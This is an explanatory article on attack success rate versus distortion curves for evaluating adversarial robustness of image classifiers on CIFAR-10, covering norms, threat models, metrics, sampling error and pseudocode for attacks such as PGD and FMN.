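# Attack success rate versus distortion curves for adversarial attacks, and CIFAR-10 as their testbed

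## Adversarial examples and how perturbations are measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers run these attacks to find out what a hostile party could do to a working system and to estimate a model's worst-case behavior. They usually report a success rate, which is the share of images on which the attack works when it may change each image by some fixed amount. An attack success rate versus distortion curve shows this rate for every amount of change within a range. Many published comparisons use CIFAR-10, which the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page lists as 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes and traces to Krizhevsky (2009), *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*.

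A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. The neural networks attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compute a probability for each class, and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. If the correct label is $y$, an untargeted attack looks for a nearby image $x'$ with $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack fixes a wrong label $t$ beforehand and requires $C(x') = t$, which is harder because any image that meets a targeted goal also meets the untargeted one. With ten classes there are nine possible targets, and the smallest change that succeeds untargeted is the smallest of the nine minimum targeted changes.

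*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), introduced the term "adversarial examples". They found that hardly perceptible changes could make a network mislabel images it had got right, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to 0%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network.

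*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are close enough to linear for many small changes to the input to add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input has 3,072 numbers and every weight has magnitude $m$. If an attacker moves each number by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions all add and the sum shifts by about $92m$. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is under $2m$.

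Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the model must have classified the original image correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that many authors require this and some do not. Without the requirement, an untargeted attack on a model that is right on 80% of images "succeeds" on the other 20% without changing them. The success rates here leave out images that the model already misclassifies.

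### Norms and pixel scales

"Nearby" needs a number. A 32×32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values in all. Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves a list of 3,072 differences, $v = x' - x$, and a norm turns that list into a single size. The general formula is

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one value, $\max_i |v_i|$. The ℓ0 "norm" is defined separately, as the number of values that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.

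An image with values on a scale from 0 to 1 could be changed in a diffuse or a concentrated way. For example, a diffuse change could move all 3,072 values by 8/255, or about 0.031, while a concentrated change could move ten values by 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged.

| Norm | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 | Ten values moved by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ℓ1 | 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
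| ℓ2 | √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 | √10 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 0.5 |

Which change is bigger depends on the norm. The diffuse change is 19 times as large as the concentrated one in ℓ1 and a sixteenth as large in ℓ∞, while in ℓ2 the two differ by only a tenth. A claim that one attack needs "less distortion" than another therefore means little without a specified norm. Even ℓ0 has two versions. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels rather than individual colour values, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colours changed, so the diffuse change has size 1,024 and the concentrated one has a size between four and ten.

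A limit in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ limit permits a change of 8/255 to every value, which has an ℓ2 size more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit permits a change of 0.5 to a single value, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows, but only 2.3/255 per value if the change is spread evenly over the whole image. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a success rate under one limit cannot be directly converted into a success rate under the other.

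The scale of the pixel values is a second source of confusion. Digital images commonly store each value as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest possible step is then 1/255, about 0.004, and 8/255 is eight steps. Converting back to the 0–255 scale multiplies the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes by 255 and leaves ℓ0 unchanged. The diffuse change therefore has an ℓ2 size of 1.74 on the 0–1 scale and about 443 on the 0–255 scale.

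Papers do not always state which scale their distortion figures use. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested with a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The 8 is on the 0–255 scale and the 0.3 is on the 0–1 scale, so the MNIST limit is almost ten times as large. Preprocessing can also change the scale: Goodfellow and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 result at a limit of 0.1, but they had first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 does not correspond to 0.1 on raw pixels. Szegedy and colleagues report a root-mean-square distortion, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. For a 784-pixel MNIST image that divisor is 28, so their 0.058 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6.

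### The two problems an attack may solve

Attacks fall into two families according to the problem they try to solve. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write down both. A fixed-budget attack starts from a perturbation budget ε, the largest distortion it may use, and looks within that limit for the image on which the model does worst:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^{3072}.$$

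Here $J$ is a loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The last condition, which Dong and colleagues leave implicit, keeps every value within the range of a real image. A minimum-norm attack has no budget. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') \neq y, \quad x' \in [0,1]^{3072}.$$

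For a targeted attack, the condition $C(x') \neq y$ becomes $C(x') = t$, and the fixed-budget version pushes the model's output towards $t$ instead of away from $y$. The minimum-norm problem appeared in this literature before the fixed-budget one. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in 2013 for targeted attacks, using the ℓ2 norm.

The loss in the fixed-budget problem is a proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong label, and increasing the loss does not always change the label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.3 guarantees a wrong label, and a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a right one. Between those values, either is possible. The fixed-budget problem also does not favor smaller changes, so its solution may use the whole budget even when a fraction of it would have been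 enough to produce a wrong label.

Solving the minimum-norm problem gives more information than a fixed-budget attack because the result applies to every budget instead of just one. If $r(x)$ is the exact smallest distortion that produces an adversarial example for an image $x$, then an adversarial example exists within a budget ε exactly when ε is at least $r(x)$.

In practice, nobody can count on solving either problem exactly. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Attacks are approximations. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distortion, but a failed one may mean either that there is none or that the attack was too weak to find it. Any distortion that an attack reports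 is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and any accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy against a perfect attacker.

### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without a description of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues call this description a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They consider it necessary even for research with no security motive, because without it no experiment could disprove the claim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same dimensions in its terminology for attacks on machine learning. It calls the attacks described here "evasion attacks", which alter the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training.

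An attacker may want any misclassification or a particular one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of someone hiding malware from a detector, who wants the detector to label a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error.

An attacker's capability is what the attacker may change and by how much. For images, this usually means a norm and a budget, and both are part of any robustness claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. A successful attack with an ℓ∞ distortion below 0.1 is worth knowing about but does not refute that claim, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 size of up to 5.5.

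Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of what an attacker may know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, the gradients (the rates at which the loss changes with each input value) and how any defence works. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's internals, so they train a substitute model on the same data, attack it and try the resulting images on the target. A score-based attacker can submit images to the target and read its output probabilities, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Both usually face a limit on the number of queries they can make, which is part of their capability.

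Dong and colleagues class everything except white-box access as "black-box". NIST has a middle category, grey-box, which includes attackers who hold data distributed like the training data, so a transfer attack that Dong and colleagues call black-box can be grey-box under NIST's definitions. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators in any setting assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

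### Judging at a single budget

Budgets enter the making of models as well as the testing of them. Adversarial training is the practice of training a model on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with a cheap one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues later gave it the form

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

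where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta$ for the change to the image and $L$ for the loss. The inner part is the fixed-budget problem from above, and the outer part adjusts the model to make the attacker's best result as poor as possible. Whoever trains the model has to choose an ε before starting, and the natural place to test it afterwards is at that same ε.

Mądry and colleagues chose a perturbation limit of 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 model. The model classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step gradient attack at that limit. These two figures don't show how accuracy changes at other limits. Most of the drop of 41.5 percentage points could have occurred by 1/255 or only near 8/255, and the images still classified correctly at 8/255 might be misclassified at 9/255 or remain correct up to 20/255. Mądry and colleagues also tested other limits.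 Their MNIST model, trained at 0.3, kept most of its accuracy up to that limit and then lost accuracy sharply just beyond it, which a test at 0.3 could not have revealed.

Using a single budget gives a leaderboard one number to rank by. Croce and colleagues use values established in the literature, chosen so that a permitted change should not alter what the image shows. But the ranking may depend on the budget. Dong and colleagues found that two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models swapped ranks under white-box attack between budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, and they concluded that a comparison at one setting cannot establish that one defence is better than another. How much information is lost when a paper judges an attack or a defence at a single budget, and how much of it can the whole curve restore?

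## What an attack success rate versus distortion curve shows

An attack success rate versus distortion curve, or ASR–distortion curve, begins with one number per image: the smallest distortion at which the attack produces a wrong label. Call this distance $d_i$ for image $x_i$, and set $d_i = \infty$ if the attack never succeeds on that image. Suppose the test set has $N$ images and the model classifies $M$ of them correctly before any attack. For each budget ε, the curve gives the share of those $M$ images whose distance is ε or less:

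$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{\,i : C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ d_i \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The curve is the cumulative distribution function of the smallest adversarial distances the attack finds for the $M$ images. It starts at zero, rises by $1/M$ whenever ε reaches another image's distance, and never falls. Minimum-norm attacks return these distances directly, while fixed-budget attacks have to be run at several budgets to find them. Because the distances are upper bounds on the true minima, the measured curve lies on or below that of a perfect attack.

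### Success rates, accuracy and their denominators

Dong and colleagues define success one budget at a time. Write $A_\varepsilon(x)$ for the image that an attack returns for $x$ under budget ε, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ for a function that equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The accuracy under attack and the untargeted success rate are then

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(A_\varepsilon(x_i)) = y_i\big),$$

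$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(A_\varepsilon(x_i)) \neq y_i\big).$$

For a targeted attack with target label $t_i$, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(A_\varepsilon(x_i)) = t_i\big).$$

The untargeted rate divides by the $M$ images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the targeted rate divides by all $N$ images, so a targeted curve can start above zero. Dong and colleagues chose each target at random from the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10. The model of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of the unmodified test images, and for about one in nine of those, the predicted label should already match the target. The model's targeted curve would therefore start near 1.4%.

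The budget-by-budget and distance-based definitions agree as long as an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. Minimum-norm attacks always meet this condition, because Dong and colleagues let them return the original image whenever the change they found exceeds ε. A fixed-budget attack may violate it, since searching a large ball can miss an adversarial example found by searching a smaller one. Keeping the smallest successful distortion for each image removes any resulting dips in the curve.

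For untargeted attacks, the ASR–distortion curve and the accuracy curve convert into each other. Count every image that the model misclassifies without an attack as wrong at all budgets. The images still classified correctly at ε are then the original $M$ minus those that the attack has defeated, so $N \cdot \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon) = M - M \cdot \mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)$. Since $M = N \cdot \mathrm{Acc}(0)$, dividing both sides by $M$ and rearranging gives

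$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Acc}(0)}.$$

The counting rule matters because a transfer attack run on every test image may push some misclassified images into their correct class, and the accuracy under attack then includes images that were never among the $M$. Both accuracies must also come from the same images, and the model must classify each image the same way on every pass. A defence that adds random noise can misclassify an image on one pass and classify it correctly on the next.

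### A worked example

Consider an example with ten images, two of which the model misclassifies before any attack. The attack succeeds on the other eight at distortions of 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Each row of the table gives the values that hold from its distortion budget up to the next one listed.

| Budget (1/255) | Images defeated | ASR | Robust accuracy | 1 − robust accuracy |
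|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.5% | 30% | 70% |
| 9 | 6 | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 12 | 7 | 87.5% | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At a budget of 8, the attack succeeds on five of the eight images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the ASR is 62.5%. The model still classifies three of the ten images correctly, so robust accuracy is 30%, and the conversion gives the same ASR, 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625. One minus robust accuracy is 70%, because it also counts the two images that the model misclassified without an attack.

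The choice of denominator can matter when two models differ in clean accuracy. In the benchmark of Dong and colleagues, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues (FGSM) left two CIFAR-10 defences with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, 56.0%. One was the model of Mądry and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and the other was ADP, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions, with 94.1%. By the conversion, the attack succeeded on 35.9% of the images that Mądry and colleagues' model had right and on 40.5% of those that ADP had right. A user who cares about the share of correct answers under attack would call this a tie, while someone who wants to know how often an attacker can spoil a correct answer would not. (The tie depends on the weak attack. Under BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, ADP fell to 12.2% and the other model only to 48.3%.)

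### Means, medians and single budgets

Carlini and colleagues mention two common ways to define robustness: the worst-case loss at a given budget, and the average or median minimum distance. If the loss counts errors, all these measures come from the same set of minimum distances. The success rate at a budget is the height of the curve there. The median is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%, and the mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line.

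In the example the median distance is 4.5/255 and the mean is 6.875/255. Each number is compatible with very different curves:

- **Success rate at 8/255.** It would still be 62.5% if all five defeated images had fallen at 1/255, or if the other three had held out to 100/255.
- **Median.** It depends only on the two middle distances, 4 and 5. If the hardest image had fallen at 200 instead of 20, the median would not have moved, but the mean would have risen to 29.4.
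- **Mean.** Seven images at 7/255 and one at 6/255 also have a mean of 6.875/255. An attack with those distances defeats nothing at 5/255 and everything at 7/255.

The choice of images also affects the median and mean. If the two misclassified images are counted at distance zero, the median falls to 3 and the mean to 5.5. Dong and colleagues appear to have counted misclassified images this way. For BIM on the model of Mądry and colleagues, they report a median of 0.030, slightly below 8/255 (about 0.031), and a robust accuracy of 48.3% at 8/255. Among correctly classified images alone, the success rate at that budget is only 44.7%, so the median for those images would be above 8/255.

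The two kinds of summary disagree in one case from the same benchmark. When Dong and colleagues transferred BIM examples from a substitute model, ADP had higher accuracy at 8/255 than the model of Mądry and colleagues, 71.4% against 70.2%, but a smaller median distance, 0.048 against 0.055. The rankings differ because the accuracy curves cross somewhere between those distortions.

### Reading the curve

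The height of the curve at a given budget is the share of images that the attack defeats within that budget. A reader can also start from a success rate and find the budget that an attacker needs to reach it. In the example, an attacker needs a budget of 4/255 to defeat half of the images and 9/255 to defeat three quarters.

Between any two budgets, the curve rises by the share of images whose distances lie between them, so it is steepest where the distances are concentrated. In the example, it rises by 25 percentage points from 1/255 to 2/255 and stays flat from 5/255 to 8/255, so an attacker gains nothing by increasing the budget within that last range. Where the curve is steep, a small difference in budget can change the reported result a lot, so a comparison between papers that used slightly different budgets means little.

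The right-hand tail contains the images that are hardest to attack. The curve reaches 100% at the largest distance in the set, so that point depends on a single image. Without its hardest image, the example would reach 100% at 12/255 instead of 20/255. The point also tends to move right as the test set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually hard image. The budget at which the curve passes 90% or 95% is a more stable measure.

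Attacks that have all reached a 100% success rate cannot be told apart at larger budgets. Dong and colleagues found that BIM, its momentum variant and the minimum-norm attack DeepFool all reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.0% accuracy at 8/255. The median distortion each attack needed was 0.002 or 0.003, less than a tenth of that budget. Any differences between these attacks would therefore appear only at budgets below 8/255. If a curve levels off below 100%, the attack failed on the remaining images at every budget tried, which can indicate a faulty evaluation.

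### Averages over successes only

Many attacks fail on some images, and a failed attack has no distortion to average. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports the success rate together with a "conditional average distortion", the mean over the images on which the attack succeeded.

Suppose a second attack on the ten images finds the same distances as the first but fails on the two hardest images. Its average over successes is 23/6, or about 3.8, while the first attack averages 6.875. The second attack is worse, but its average is lower because it excludes the two largest distances.

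Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which they attacked an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, and measured distortion in the ℓ2 norm.

| Attack | Success rate | Average distortion over successes |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 95% | 6.43 |
| Smoothed version of Carlini and Wagner | 75% | 6.22 |
| FGSM | 6% | 6.40 |

FGSM failed on 94% of the images, yet its average distortion is slightly lower than the Carlini and Wagner attack's. The smoothed attack also has a slightly lower average than the original, but the extra images on which the original succeeded may account for the whole difference. If the original attack averaged 6.22 on three quarters of the images, it would need to average only about 7.2 on the further 20% to reach its overall average of 6.43. A curve can show whether that happened, which the two averages cannot,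 because each attack's failures stay in the denominator and limit how high its curve rises.

The median can account for failures if the evaluator counts them as infinite distances. The second attack on the ten images then has the distances 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 9, ∞ and ∞, and its median is still 4.5. The median over successes only would be 3. This method does not work for the mean, because a single infinite distance makes the mean infinite.

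### Sampling error

A curve measured on a test set estimates the curve for the wider population of images from which the test set came. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images is still classified correctly at some budget, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 68% accuracy, this is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, or roughly ±2.9 and ±0.9 points. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet, so their ImageNet curves are about three times as uncertain. For an ASR, $n$ is $M$, the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

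These intervals apply to one budget at a time. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on cumulative distributions, gives a band for the whole curve. With 95% confidence, every point on the measured ASR curve is within 4.3 percentage points of its population value if $M$ is 1,000, and within 1.4 if $M$ is 10,000.

Comparing two attacks on the same images can be more precise than comparing them on independent samples, because both attacks face the same easy and hard cases. If, out of 1,000 images, one attack succeeds on 25 that the other misses and fails on 5 that the other defeats, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Treating the results as independent samples at 68% accuracy would give a standard error of about 2.1 points and make the difference look like noise. Calculating the smaller figure requires the results for each image, which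 a published curve does not contain.

A small gap between two curves can still be due to chance. Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, adopted Dong and colleagues' formulas and drew accuracy curves for 1,000 scanned documents. Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack at a budget of 0.02, one network kept 87.7% accuracy with adversarial training alone and 88.1% with adversarial training plus two image-processing defences. The difference is four documents. Even if the two versions disagreed only on those four, and each was equally likely to be right on any of them, the same version would be right on all four one time in eight.

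A larger test set reduces only the error from the choice of images. If the attack is too weak, the curve will be too low even with ten thousand images.

### Origins of the curve

The curve has roots in research on spam filters and malware detectors. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) considers a spammer who may add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. Because the filters were linear, the best attack could be found exactly, by changing the words with the largest weights first. The researchers trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on 10,000 more. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. As the word limit rose, their performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero at limits between 30 and 50 words. One filter outperformed the others at every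 limit, but a designer who measured performance only without an attack would have had no reason to choose it.

That study plotted a measure of detection quality against the number of words. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, came closer to the modern curve by plotting the share of malicious PDF files that a detector missed against the number of keywords an attacker could add. The curves start at the detector's ordinary miss rate, so they correspond to one minus robust accuracy among the malicious files. Linear detectors missed almost every file after five to ten additions. The curves for neural networks rose much more slowly, largely because the attack stalled in wide regions where the networks' gradients were close to zero. The attack evaded the networks far more often when the researchers added a term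 that steered it towards known harmless files, which showed that the first curves had overstated the networks' security.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call such a plot a "security evaluation curve" and allow any measure of attack strength on the horizontal axis, including the number of corrupted examples added to the training data. They argue that an evaluator should give the attacker a budget and let it maximize the model's error within that budget, rather than look for minimal perturbations. The resulting curve bounds the damage: if the change is at most ε, performance drops by at most δ. Minimal perturbations describe only an average level of change.

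This objection holds for a study that reports only the average distance, but it is weaker for one that keeps the distance for every image, because the cumulative distribution of exact minimum distances is the same curve that a perfect fixed-budget attacker would produce. Biggio and Roli point out that high-confidence attacks also transfer better between models and defeated several defences proposed against minimal perturbations. With real attacks, though, neither approach guarantees the δ.

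Later authors gave the curve other names and sometimes other denominators. The "operating characteristic" of Zhang and colleagues is the ASR–distortion curve, with correctly classified images as the denominator. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a "robustness curve" that plots the share of all inputs that are misclassified either unchanged or after some permitted change. Despite its name, this curve rises as robustness falls, and it equals one minus robust accuracy against a perfect attacker. The paper's "margin curve" counts every input whose predicted label a permitted change can alter, whether or not the original prediction was right. If the distances in the worked example are exact, the robustness curve is at 70% at 8/255, while the ASR is 62.5%. If the predicted labels of the two misclassified images first change at 3/255 and 15/255, the margin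 curve is at 60% at 8/255.

Göpfert and colleagues also examined how far the shape of a curve depends on the norm. They proved that a linear classifier's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves differ only by a horizontal stretch. With more complicated decision boundaries, the curves can have different shapes. In one of their examples, the boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to 100% at a budget of 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb in steps.

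## How the curve is computed from an attack

To compute the curve, an evaluator needs one distance for each image, and how to get it depends on the type of attack. *Adversarial Library*, an open-source collection of attack code, lists DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack under the type "Minimal" and PGD under "Budget". These types correspond to the minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks described earlier.

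### Two routes to the same curve

With a minimum-norm attack, one run per image is enough:

```
for each image x_i that the model classifies correctly:
    run the minimum-norm attack on x_i
    if it finds an image x' with C(x') ≠ y_i:
        d_i = ‖x' − x_i‖
    else:
        d_i = ∞
sort the M distances
for each budget ε on the horizontal axis:
    ASR(ε) = (number of distances ≤ ε) / M
```

The last loop does not use the model, so the evaluator can choose the budgets after running the attack and space them as finely as the plot requires. For this reason, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues consider minimum-norm attacks better suited to measuring robustness (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021).

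A fixed-budget attack can produce the same list of distances if the evaluator runs it on a grid of budgets:

```
set every d_i = ∞
for each budget ε in the grid, from smallest to largest:
    for each image x_i that still has d_i = ∞:
        run the fixed-budget attack on x_i with budget ε
        if it finds an image x' with C(x') ≠ y_i:
            d_i = ‖x' − x_i‖
```

The alternative is a binary search on ε, done separately for each image:

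```
run the attack on x_i with budget ε_max
if it fails: d_i = ∞, and stop
d_i = ‖x' − x_i‖, low = 0, high = ε_max
repeat 7 times:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    run the attack on x_i with budget mid
    if it succeeds: high = mid, d_i = min(d_i, ‖x' − x_i‖)
    if it fails:    low = mid
```

Each repetition halves the interval, so if ε_max is 32/255, seven repetitions leave an interval of 0.25/255. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong and colleagues describe using this search for BIM and its momentum variant. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) draws the accuracy curves of its ImageNet models the same way, by searching for each image's smallest successful budget and then computing the share of images below each ε.

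### A fixed-budget attack in full: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that Mądry and colleagues used to train and test their models. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image and then repeats one update. For the ℓ∞ norm, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge, and a further clip keeps every value between 0 and 1.

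For example, with a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive for three steps of size 1.2, the first two steps raise it to 106.2 and 107.4. The third would raise it to 108.6, but the projection cuts this to 108. The value stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

For the ℓ2 norm, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign, so the whole step has length α. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction.

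BIM, as Dong and colleagues define it, uses the same update as PGD but starts from the original image rather than a random point. A random start lets the evaluator run PGD several times on one image and reach different end points. This helps because the loss usually has many local maxima, and an attack can get stuck at one where the model still classifies the image correctly. The image counts as defeated if any run succeeds.

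### A minimum-norm attack in full: FMN

Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes similar gradient steps but changes the radius as it goes. It shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. In place of cross-entropy it uses the margin

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

where $f_j$ is the model's score for class $j$ before the scores become probabilities (its logit). The margin is negative exactly when another class scores higher than the correct one. For an untargeted attack that starts from the original image, the procedure is as follows:

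```
δ = 0, best = none
for k = 1, ..., K:
    compute the margin L and its gradient g at x + δ
    if L < 0:
        if δ is smaller than best, or best is none: best = δ
        ε = min((1 − γ)·ε, ‖best‖_p)
    else if best exists:
        ε = (1 + γ)·ε
    else:
        ε = ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖g‖_q
    δ = δ − α·g / ‖g‖_2
    project δ onto the ball of radius ε
    clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
    reduce γ and α
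return best
```

Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius by treating the model as linear. A change of ℓp size $r$ can lower a linear function with gradient $g$ by at most $r\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so ℓ2 pairs with itself and ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1. Reducing a margin of $L$ to zero therefore takes a further distance of $L/\|g\|_q$. If the margin is 2 and the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 60, the estimated ℓ∞ distance is 2/60, or about 8.5/255. Networks are not linear, so the attack recomputes the estimate at every step until it succeeds.

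After that, the radius moves up and down around the decision boundary. Suppose that an image's true minimum distance is 9/255, that the attack has just succeeded at a radius of 10/255 and that γ is 0.05. If the gradient steps keep up, the radius shrinks to 9.5 and 9.03, where the attack still succeeds, and then to 8.57, where it must fail. The next expansion brings it back to about 9.0. Smaller values of γ make these swings narrower, so the attack reduces γ from its starting value $\gamma_0$ to its final value $\gamma_K$ on a cosine schedule:

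$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\Big(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big).$$

Pintor and colleagues reduced γ from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001. The step size α follows the same kind of schedule. Only the projection and the paired norm $q$ depend on the choice of norm. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

The attack can also start from an image that the model already assigns to another class. A ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original finds a point near the boundary, and FMN continues from there. Every run can then return an adversarial example, though possibly a distant one, so the curve eventually reaches 100%. This means that failed runs can no longer be detected from a curve that levels off below 100%.

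### Other attacks in common use

The attack of Carlini and Wagner replaces the requirement of a wrong label with a penalty. In the untargeted ℓ2 form that Dong and colleagues used, it minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\; 0\big),$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits. The penalty is zero once another class overtakes the correct one, and from then on only the distance matters. To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner write each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimize over $w$.

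Choosing $c$ is difficult. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger distortions than necessary. Using the smallest $c$ that produced a success gave a result within 5% of the best 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search over $c$ for each image. The penalty also affects the distortion. With random targets on MNIST, their logit penalty gave a mean ℓ2 distortion of 3.47 and one based on cross-entropy gave 4.35, both with a 100% success rate.

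Repeating the optimization for each $c$ is slow. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) contrasts penalty methods, which are general but slow, with faster methods designed for a specific distance. Its attack, ALMA, uses a penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight during a single run.

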